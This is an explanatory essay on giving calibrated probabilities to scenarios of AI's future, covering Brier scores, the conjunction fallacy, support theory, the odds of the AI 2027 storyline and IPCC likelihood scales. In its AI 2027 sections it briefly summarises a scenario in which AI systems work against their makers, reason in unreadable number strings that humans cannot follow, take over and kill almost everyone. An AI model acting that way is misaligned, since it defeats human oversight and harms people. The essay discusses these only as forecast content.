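# Assigning calibrated probabilities to scenarios of AI's future

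## Scenarios, degrees of belief and calibration

Governments, think tanks and forecasting groups publish scenarios describing how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop over the coming years. In some, progress stalls and AI remains limited to useful but narrow products. In others, AI systems take over most office work by 2030 or escape human control. Anyone who has to plan around these scenarios, such as a finance ministry official, will want to know how likely each one is. A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they assign match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the things they rate at 70% come to pass. Climate researchers also work with sets of alternative futures and had to consider how likely those futures are earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

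### Scenario, projection and forecast

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, a glossary in the IPCC's sixth assessment, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on coherent and internally consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices or the pace of technological change. It adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". People write them to see what would follow from a development or a decision. A storyline is a scenario told as a narrative that gives the order of events and their causes.

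A projection is narrower. It gives a possible course of some quantity, often computed with a model, on assumptions that may or may not come true. "If spending on AI data centres doubles every two years, they will use this much electricity in 2030" is a projection, and its author takes no position on whether spending will double. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is. A conditional forecast is between the two, because the forecaster assumes that a stated scenario comes true and then says what they would actually expect in that case.

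Writers use the word "scenario" in different ways. The IPCC's *The definition and purpose of scenarios* (2007) noted that some studies use it for a best guess at the most likely outcome, while others attach explicit likelihoods, with a large subjective component, to a range of outcomes. Usage varies as much in writing about AI. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues tell a single dated storyline, which they call their best guess and one of many possible futures. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios and treats their likelihood as outside its scope. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also describes five, each with two endings, and gives none a probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, survey respondents estimate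 the probability that each of three scenarios, slow, moderate and rapid progress, will best describe the world of 2030.

### Degrees of belief over a partition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability: how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is in it, and a physical chance that exists whatever anyone thinks. Probabilities assigned to AI scenarios are nearly always of the second kind, which philosophers call degrees of belief, or credences, and measure on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people with different information can hold different credences without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

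Some uncertainty comes from physical randomness. A radium atom, for example, has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and that probability is a property of the atom. Uncertainty about AI in 2030, by contrast, comes largely from not knowing how much current methods can achieve or what companies and governments will do. Some of this ignorance will shrink as evidence arrives.

Credences still have to obey the rules of probability to be consistent with each other. In the standard version, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, no probability is below 0, the whole space of possibilities has probability 1, and the probabilities of possibilities that exclude each other add up. The most important consequence for scenarios is that the probabilities in a partition must sum to 1. A partition is a set of possibilities of which exactly one must come true, like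 the six possible results of rolling a die. If a forecaster gives slow progress 0.4, moderate 0.5 and rapid 0.1, and later raises rapid to 0.2, she must lower the other two by a total of 0.1.

Conditional forecasts follow the same axioms. The probability of A given B is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. Suppose our forecaster thinks a sharp fall in employment has a probability of 0.6 if progress is rapid. She gives rapid progress a probability of 0.1, so her probability that both happen is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. A reader who sees only the 0.6 could easily mistake it for a prediction of mass unemployment.

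The rules include no method for choosing the initial probabilities. Someone who gives rapid progress 0.9 and splits the rest evenly among the other scenarios follows the rules as well as someone who gives it 0.1.

Few published scenario sets are partitions. The Government Office for Science states that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, that the real future will contain elements of each, and that the world could pass from one into another. Probabilities for overlapping scenarios can properly add up to more than 1. If a set has gaps, they should add up to less, because some probability belongs to futures the set leaves out. One way to create a partition is to divide a measurable quantity, such as the length of task that an AI system can finish unaided, into bins so that every value falls into exactly one. Another is to ask, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, which of three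 scenarios would "most closely match" the world of 2030. Barring a tie, exactly one will be the closest, though it may still be a poor match.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It is a property of a series of forecasts, so a single forecast of 70% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, whatever the outcome.

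Weather forecasters have the longest practice in checking calibration. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. Rain was more frequent when forecasters had given it a higher probability, but when they put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. They could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but they overstated the difference.

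*Calibeating* (2022), a paper on how to judge and improve forecasters, measures such a mismatch with a calibration score. To calculate it, one groups the occasions on which a forecaster stated the same probability, finds how often the event happened in each group, and averages the squared gaps between the stated probability and that frequency over all occasions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0. The paper then compares two forecasters in a place where wet and dry days alternate. One gives a 100% chance of rain before every wet day and 0% before every dry day, while the other gives 50% every day. In the long run both score 0, because it rains on half of the days when the second says 50%, but only the first forecaster's predictions help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

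The second forecaster is stating the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, which anyone with a record of past weather can do. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the same point about rain and says that such a forecast lacks sharpness, or refinement, which concerns how much information a forecast carries. Sharper forecasts let people fit their decisions to what they stand to gain or lose. They are also harder to keep calibrated, so a forecaster who cares only about calibration has a reason to make less sharp forecasts.

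The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* point out, citing the philosopher James Joyce, that one set of beliefs can be better calibrated than another even though the other gives every truth a higher probability and every falsehood a lower one. In the land of alternating rain, a third forecaster might say 80% before each wet day and 20% before each dry one. Because it always rains when he says 80% and never when he says 20%, he is miscalibrated, with a score of 0.04. Yet he is closer to the truth every day than the perfectly calibrated man who always says 50%.

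### Scoring a three-way forecast

A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known, and a good one measures both calibration and sharpness. Brier proposed the most widely used one in the same 1950 paper. It applies to any partition. For each possibility, one squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the possibility came true and 0 if it did not, and then adds the squares. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the wrong possibility scores 2, so lower is better. The score for a series of forecasts is the average of their scores.

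A forecast of 0.4 for slow progress, 0.5 for moderate and 0.1 for rapid scores (0.4 − 0)² + (0.5 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.42 if progress turns out moderate. If progress turns out rapid, it scores 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.22, and about two thirds of that penalty comes from giving rapid progress only 0.1. Someone who claims no opinion and gives each possibility a third scores 0.67 whatever happens. Someone who gives moderate progress a probability of 1 scores 0 if right and 2 if wrong.

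| Outcome | Slow 0.4, moderate 0.5, rapid 0.1 | One third each | Moderate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.62 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Moderate | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Rapid | 1.22 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Expected, if one believes 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The bottom row shows why the rule favours honesty. It gives the score the forecaster should expect from each forecast, weighting each outcome by the probability she believes it has. Stating her real opinion gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score of the three, and no other forecast would do better. Let p be the probabilities she believes and f those she states. Her expected score is then 1 minus the sum of the squared p's, plus the sum of the squared differences between f and p. The first part depends only on how unsure she is, not on what she states. The second part penalises any departure from her beliefs and is zero only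 when f equals p. Shading the forecast slightly, to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, would raise her expected score from 0.58 to 0.60.

Other rules that look just as reasonable lack this property. Suppose a tournament scored each forecaster by the probability she had put on whatever happened. Our forecaster would expect 0.42 from an honest answer and 0.50 from putting everything on moderate, so she would do well to exaggerate. Brier worried that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather, and he called this kind of gaming hedging. Under his own rule, he wrote, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Statisticians call a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her true probabilities. The psychologist Yates lists the logarithmic and spherical rules as proper, along with the quadratic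 family to which Brier's belongs. A proper rule encourages honesty only in forecasters who want a good expected score, not in those who would rather make headlines.

The Brier score also distinguishes between the forecasters that calibration could not tell apart. *Calibeating* gives a score of 0 for the one who foresees every wet day and 1/4 for the one who always says 50%. The 1/4 comes from the common yes/no version of the score, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. This version counts only the squared error on "yes", so it gives half of what Brier's original formula would. Published scores are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same version. Brier's own example uses the original formula for ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Saying 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42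 (the match with the figure for "moderate" above is a coincidence). The actual forecaster, who varied the probability from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19.

Checking ten rain forecasts takes a few days, but a forecast about AI in 2030 has only one outcome, which comes years later. A single score of 1.22 does not show that 0.1 was a bad estimate, since events with a probability of one in ten do sometimes happen. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

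### Scenarios whose readers want odds

An earlier difficulty is that people usually choose a set of scenarios to widen thinking. For the first version of its scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science had experts vote on a shortlist of thirteen combinations and kept the five they judged most diverse and informative. The Centre for Future Generations left out a world in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy and the list had to stay short. These are sensible ways to choose scenarios for testing a plan. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on their probability.

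Readers still ask for the odds. When Daniel Kokotajlo discussed *AI 2027* on the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the host quickly asked what future to expect. Kokotajlo answered that the storyline seemed the most likely one to its authors, but that the real future would probably differ from it in many ways. When scenarios are not ranked by likelihood, a reader may assign them equal probabilities. For the five British scenarios, that gives 20% to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually every cognitive task. But the same document groups its five scenarios into three trajectories of technical progress, and "Take-Off" is the only scenario in one of them. Equal probabilities for the trajectories would give it 33%. The difference comes entirely from how the document arranges its scenarios.

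## What the probability of a scenario refers to

On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called *AI 2027* the most likely future but expected the real one to differ. These claims are consistent because a storyline can be likelier than any other and still be very unlikely. For example, 7 is the most likely total of two dice but comes up only one time in six. An official who asks for "the probability of *AI 2027*" could mean the probability of at least three different events, and one person's probabilities for those events could differ by a factor of a million.

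Someone who asks for the probability of a scenario may mean the probability that every detail happens in order and on schedule. They may mean the probability of a range of outcomes that the scenario represents, such as AI overtaking human experts by the end of 2027. Or they may want to know which of several scenarios will most closely match events, as the Forecasting Research Institute asked in its survey.

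### One forecaster, several answers

Suppose a forecaster in April 2025 is estimating when AI will first match human experts at practically all intellectual work, a milestone researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). She assigns a 5% probability to AGI arriving before 2027, 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030. She assigns the remaining 50% to later years or to AGI never arriving.

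Suppose a forecaster is asked how likely each of three storylines is to be the closest match to what happens. One is *AI 2027*, another has AGI arriving in 2032, and in the third it does not arrive before 2050. If she judges closeness by date alone, *AI 2027* will be the closest match if AGI arrives in any year up to 2029, so she gives it 42%. If a fourth storyline is added in which AGI arrives in 2030, it becomes the closest match for 2029, and *AI 2027* drops to 32% even though her views about AI have not changed.

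| Event | Her probability |
|---|---|
| Every detail of *AI 2027* happens | Far below one in a million |
| AGI arrives in 2027 | 15% |
| AGI arrives by the end of 2027 | 20% |
| *AI 2027* is the closest of three storylines | 42% |
| *AI 2027* is the closest of four storylines | 32% |

Real storylines differ in more than their dates, which makes the closest match harder to identify. If AGI arrives in 2027 but the United States and China have already signed a treaty to control it, that world could be closer to *AI 2027* or to a peaceful storyline set in 2032, depending on how much each difference counts. Somebody has to decide that, and two people who agree about everything that will happen could still decide differently.

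### What the authors of *AI 2027* said about its odds

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Early in 2027, its AI systems take over the company's programming, and China steals one of them. The systems then speed up AI research until they far surpass people around the end of the year. After a warning that the AI is working against its makers, a committee votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems with their own goals run practically everything by 2030 and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and people stay in control.

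The authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. The slowdown ending shows what they thought success would most likely look like. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that they also worried a single ending would make them look too confident. The British government's scenarios are meant for testing plans, whereas the stated goal of *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy". It is a forecast told as a story, so it makes sense to ask how likely it is.

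Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that the probability of literally this scenario is "extremely small" and that every added claim lowers it, though he expected many broad similarities with what actually happens. Some details are acknowledged guesses. In the storyline, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo said he was not confident that Vance would even run. The authors also had to choose particular goals for the AI, and Lifland recalled giving their choice perhaps 10% or 20%. If one assigns 15% to the goals and 30% to the election result, and treats them as independent, those two details alone make the storyline's probability at most 4.5%.

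The team's confidence also varied across the storyline. Their role-playing exercise based on it, which they have run more than 30 times, starts in April 2027. The *About Us* page of AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, describes that as the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

Whether 2027 was the authors' best guess for the date depends on whether "best guess" means the modal year or the median. The modal year is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For the forecaster above, the modal year for AGI is 2027, with a probability of only 15%, but her median is the end of 2030, because so much of her probability lies in later years. *AI 2027* now carries a note that 2027 was likewise its authors' modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying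 how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians for AGI at the time of publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the work began. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the date partly because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the storyline as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

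The difference between a modal year and a median matters when forecasts change. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Several newspapers reported a later prediction, but they compared the old modal year, 2027, with a new median. This made the change in Kokotajlo's forecast look about a year bigger than it was.

The storyline runs faster than its authors' medians partly because of how they built it. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave it out every month, yet the chance of at least one such event over 30 months is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. A story built this way therefore contains fewer surprises than one should expect. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more, although any particular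 surprise would have been easy to attack as far-fetched.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, adds that surprises do not cancel out, because a war over Taiwan or strict regulation could delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough could hasten it. Its author broadly shared the AI 2027 team's outlook but put the median version of events around 2030 or 2031 and predicted that the storyline would look too fast in hindsight.

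### How likely steps make an unlikely storyline

Under the conjunction rule, two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. The probability of a chain of events is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Suppose a storyline has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have. The cumulative probability falls below half at the fourth step and reaches 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, at the tenth. A reader can therefore find every step convincing even though the whole storyline is unlikely.

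The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus based his main objection in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* on this rule. He called the AI 2027 storyline a "house of improbable longshots" and complained that its authors had not estimated the odds of each one. For illustration, he supposed that the storyline needs eight developments, gave each what he considered a generous probability of 5%, and assumed for simplicity that they were independent. The product is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, or one chance in 26 billion.

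The result of that calculation is so low mainly because it treats the steps as independent. Several of the steps in *AI 2027* have a common cause, since an AI that is good at AI research makes many later advances more likely. If the first development has a probability of 5% and each of the other seven has 70% once the earlier ones have happened, the result is 0.05 × 0.7⁷, or about 0.4%. That is roughly a hundred million times Marcus's figure. Dependence can also make a storyline less likely. For instance, a leaked warning that an AI is out of control should make the government less likely to let the race continue. This objection to assuming independence doesn't apply to the storyline with ten steps at 80%, because those figures already take the earlier steps into account.

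The number of steps also depends partly on who counts them, because any step can be split in two. If the original step had a probability of 80%, each half should get about 89%, so that their product is still 80%. Someone who gives every half 80% will lower the probability of the ten-step storyline from 11% to about 1% just by splitting it into twenty steps.

Even a correct probability for the literal storyline is a poor guide to the probability of its outcome, because other routes may lead there. Suppose the ten-step storyline, with its probability of 11%, ends with AGI before 2030, and six other storylines reach the same result with a probability of 5% each. If no two of these seven storylines can happen together, AGI before 2030 has a probability of at least 41%. *AI 2027* includes some alternative routes of this kind. In its storyline, AI systems stop reasoning in readable text and start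 to think in strings of numbers that people cannot follow. *AI 2027* notes that if this does not happen, something else might play the same part, such as AI systems trained to think in an artificial language. Lifland likewise regards the biological weapon as one possible means. He thinks humanity's fate is settled once AI systems with the wrong goals are running everything.

The role-playing exercises illustrate how different routes can lead to the same outcome. Most sessions end with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task, but along the way governments sometimes fail to respond to events, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few sessions have led to a third world war. All of them start from the team's own assumptions, with an AI that can already outperform human programmers, so they are poor evidence of how often the real world would reach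 the same outcome.

Marcus's tiny probability therefore applies to the literal storyline, including the human-like pets the AI keeps in the race ending. It does not show that people will almost certainly keep control of AI, and Marcus would not rule out AGI within ten years. His point about timing is stronger. If one necessary step comes late, everything that depends on it comes late too, so a storyline without delays will tend to be too early. MIRI, on the opposite side of the debate, reached much the same conclusion in its essay, and the scenario's writers gave median dates later than those in their storyline.

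### Why added detail persuades

Marcus also mentions a famous experiment in which people judged a more detailed description to be more probable. In the experiment, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Kahneman told students about a fictional woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologists attributed this to people judging how well a description fits Linda instead of working out its probability.

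Critics replied that some respondents may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "believable". The mistake does become much rarer when the question is how many people out of a hundred fit each description. But Tversky and Kahneman had also tried a version with professional forecasters that avoids the first problem. In 1982 they asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiments, points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the shorter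 one as "suspension but no invasion".

The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. The theft of OpenBrain's AI does the same for the arms race in *AI 2027*. A reader may then think an arms race more likely than she did before, which could be justified if she had never considered the theft. But she should not think the theft and the arms race together are more likely than an arms race from any cause.

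A related effect appears when someone divides a possibility into its parts. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained it in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. A person compares how much support, or evidence, comes to mind for a possibility H with how much comes to mind for the alternative A:

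judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s stands for the amount of support. Suppose "AGI by 2030" brings to mind 2 units of support and "no AGI by 2030" brings to mind 8, so the judged probability of AGI by 2030 is 2/10, or 20%. If the same event is described as AGI by 2030 through larger models, through AI that automates research or through some new kind of algorithm, these might bring to mind 1.5, 1 and 1 units. Total support for AGI by 2030 is then 3.5, and its judged probability rises to 3.5/11.5, or about 30%, although the person judging has learned nothing new about AI. Unpacking "no AGI by 2030" in the same way lowers the judged probability of AGI by 2030.

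In a study by Tversky and Koehler, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When other students estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. People may take the mention of a cause as a hint that it is common. To test this explanation, Tversky and Koehler asked respondents to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was unrelated to family size, so it couldn't serve as a hint, but the averages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

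The formula also suggests that when experts judge a set of scenarios one by one, their probabilities may add up to more than 100%. Suppose there are three scenarios, and an expert who has just read one in full finds 3 units of support for it, but only 4 units instead of 6 for the other two lumped together as "something else". Each scenario in turn gets 3/7, or 43%, and the three add up to 129%.

In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists work through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for the future of Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 1. The exercise had the strongest effect on the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and had otherwise been the better forecasters. They were also better at imagining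 how each future could come about. An AI workshop that walks participants through several vivid scenarios and then asks for the probability of each risks the same error.

These distortions are too irregular to correct with a fixed discount. Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of a claim and its opposite should add up to 1. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 1.

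### Building a set that can take probabilities

An official who wants usable odds should attach them to defined outcomes and treat the storylines as illustrations. Each outcome needs a definition clear enough that two people looking at the same world would classify it the same way. "AI transforms the economy" is too vague, and "AGI by 2030" is little better until someone defines AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The second milestone also requires businesses to put the machines to work, but 69 years is a large gap between two phrases that many readers would treat as equivalent. Rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

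Specifying a date and a measure removes much of this ambiguity. *AI 2027* relies on one such measure, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has tracked this for years. Forecasters might be asked how long a task the best publicly tested system will be able to complete with 80% reliability on 31 December 2030, with the answers divided into less than a week, from a week up to a year, and a year or more. The drawback is that a measurable quantity may not closely match what the official cares about. *AI 2027* is very uncertain about what task length an AI would need to reach before it could replace the fictional company's programmers, and task length does not show whether the AI has dangerous goals.

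The set also needs a remainder category. In this example, it would cover the possibility that METR stops testing or that its tasks become too easy to give a meaningful result. For a set of storylines, it would cover every future that nobody has written down. Kokotajlo hopes that other people will write more branches, so that readers see many possible paths instead of one, but a contest his team held drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. The remainder for such a set should therefore get a large probability. Support theory suggests that forecasters will make it too small, because "something else" brings little to mind. Listing a few examples under it helps, as long as the other categories get about the same amount of detail.

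If the probabilities still add up to 1.29, dividing each by 1.29 makes them add up to 1. This also removes the distortion caused by the descriptions if they inflated every category's probability by the same factor. If one category is described with a gripping story and the rest with single sentences, its probability will still be too high after the division.

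## How the IPCC expresses likelihood and confidence

A probability of 70% can come from decades of measurements or from an hour's discussion among experts, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. The IPCC therefore uses two scales, one for likelihood (how probable an outcome is) and one for confidence (how good the evidence for a finding is and how far experts agree on it). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both. The Sixth Assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, followed the same guidance. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing that the panel has not formally endorsed, still cites it.

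### The two scales

The likelihood scale has seven standard terms. Authors may also use three extra ones, which have an asterisk in the table.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
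| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". "Likely" sets a minimum of roughly 66% and no maximum. When authors know enough to give a narrower range or a full probability distribution, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that to any of the words. They also tell authors who have no basis for a number to describe the state of the evidence instead of writing "about as likely as not".

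The probabilities can come from statistics, model runs or a survey of experts, but the team writing the chapter makes the final judgement. An IPCC likelihood is therefore a degree of belief that the team has agreed on. Groups tend to converge on one view and then become too sure of it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an assessment before the discussion.

To rate confidence, the team first judges the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good evidence point the same way. The team then combines the two judgements into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. More evidence or more agreement should raise confidence, but no formula sets the level, so two teams could rate "medium evidence, high agreement" differently. If the two judgements are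 too weak to support a confidence level, the team reports them instead. For example, *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) reports "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that people have contributed to the loss of ice from Antarctica.

Confidence differs from probability in that low confidence in a finding does not imply high confidence in its opposite, as Chen, Rojas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the Sixth Assessment. The evidence may be too poor to support either.

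### One finding on both scales

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. Allan and colleagues give a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with high confidence. Their very likely range is 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence).

In the Sixth Assessment, a "likely range" is one with a 66% probability of containing the true value, and a "very likely range" is one with a 90% probability. The Sixth Assessment therefore assigns about a one in three chance that climate sensitivity lies outside 2.5 to 4°C, and a one in ten chance that it lies outside 2 to 5°C.

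The confidence ratings describe the evidence behind these numbers. The IPCC drew on physical understanding of the climate, temperature records since the nineteenth century, evidence of ancient climates, and relationships across climate models between sensitivity and observable quantities. These sources rule out values below 2°C more firmly than values above 5°C, so the two ends of the range have different ratings. The range alone would not show this difference, which matters to anyone planning for the worst case.

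The previous assessment gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. "Likely" meant the same probability in both assessments, but the new range is half as wide.

Most findings in IPCC reports show only one of the two ratings. A likelihood given alone implies high or very high confidence. When Allan and colleagues write that human influence is "very likely" the main cause of the worldwide retreat of glaciers since the 1990s, they are also expressing at least high confidence in that finding.

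### Can the two scales be kept apart?

*Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, recounts complaints that the scheme was applied inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. The philosophers Jebeile and Drouet (2014), in *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*, note that IPCC authors must combine different kinds of uncertainty, which is difficult.

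The Sixth Assessment contains good evidence for the critics. Chen and colleagues explain that authors can sometimes describe the same finding in more than one way, such as "very likely" with high confidence or "likely" with very high confidence, and that they choose whichever gives the reader the most balanced picture. If authors can trade likelihood against confidence, the two scales don't measure separate things.

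Suppose a team's models give an outcome a 90% probability. The team thinks there is a 20% chance that the models share a serious flaw, in which case it would put the probability at only 50%. Its overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. If the team calls the outcome "likely" based on the 82% and adds "medium confidence" because of the possible flaw, a reader who lowers the probability for medium confidence will count the same doubt twice. If it writes "very likely, medium confidence" based on the 90%, the reader should lower the probability but cannot tell by how much.

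A probability doesn't show how easily it might change. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never heard of either team in a football match may both say 50%. An afternoon's reading could move the football forecast to 90%, while another hundred tosses would hardly change the coin forecast. A confidence rating gives readers some idea of which kind of 50% they are looking at. One goal of the IPCC's 2010 revision was to distinguish the confidence and likelihood scales better, according to its *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). Chen and colleagues cite research showing that the shared scheme made findings easier to compare across the panel's three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and ways of limiting climate change.

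This is a good argument for having two scales, but it leaves unclear whether a given probability already includes the authors' doubts about their models. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to state their assumptions and estimate how much such doubts matter. The problem largely disappears when authors give that estimate in numbers.

### Likelihood within a scenario

Unlike climate sensitivity, future temperatures depend on what people do next, so the Sixth Assessment projects warming separately for five core scenarios. In a scenario label such as SSP2-4.5, the first number identifies one of five storylines about how society develops, and the second is the approximate extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. The table gives figures from Allan and colleagues for warming relative to the late nineteenth century.

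| Scenario | Emissions | Very likely warming by 2081–2100 | Does warming pass 2°C this century? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | Very low | 1.0–1.8°C | Extremely unlikely |
| SSP1-2.6 | Low | 1.3–2.4°C | Unlikely |
| SSP2-4.5 | Intermediate | 2.1–3.5°C | Extremely likely |
| SSP3-7.0 | High | 2.8–4.6°C | Yes |
| SSP5-8.5 | Very high | 3.3–5.7°C | Yes |

Every likelihood in the table is conditional on an emissions scenario. If emissions follow SSP2-4.5, warming has a 90% probability of ending up between 2.1 and 3.5°C. Neither the table nor the rest of the assessment gives a probability that emissions will follow SSP2-4.5. Chen and colleagues write that "no likelihood is attached to the scenarios assessed in this report". Climate researchers have long argued over this policy.

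In the table, "extremely likely" beside "2°C" describes the chance of passing 2°C under one scenario, though a reader may mistake it for an overall forecast. To get an overall probability, we multiply the probability of passing 2°C under each scenario by the probability of that scenario, and add up the results. Suppose the probabilities of passing 2°C are 3%, 20% and 97% in the first three rows, which fit the terms given there, and 100% in the other two. A planner who expects strong climate policy might give the very low and low scenarios 40% each and the intermediate one 20%. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.97, or about 29%. A more pessimistic colleague who accepts the same table, but gives the low scenario 10%, the intermediate one 60% and the high one 30%, gets about 90%.

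Even in this calculation, each scenario represents a range of similar futures, and Allan and colleagues point out that the underlying storylines don't cover every possibility.

The lack of scenario probabilities matters more for later dates. For 2021–2040, the very likely range of warming is 1.2 to 1.7°C under the lowest scenario and 1.3 to 1.9°C under the highest, so a planner can nearly ignore the choice of scenario. By the end of the century, the ranges for those two scenarios no longer overlap. Some findings hold in all five scenarios, such as that warming will continue until at least the middle of the century. A planner can use these without scenario probabilities, as long as the future resembles one of the five.

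Mastrandrea and colleagues advised authors to consider rating cause and effect separately when one finding depends on another, because an effect can be nearly certain given its cause even when the cause itself is doubtful. The Sixth Assessment rates the effects of emissions but not how likely the emissions are.

### Sorting pathways by their chance of staying under a limit

Working Group III, which assesses ways of limiting climate change, instead sorts emissions pathways by how likely each would be to keep warming below a given level. These pathways are modelled courses of emissions over the century. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for the Synthesis Report, which brings the whole Sixth Assessment together, presents 1,202 of them in eight categories.

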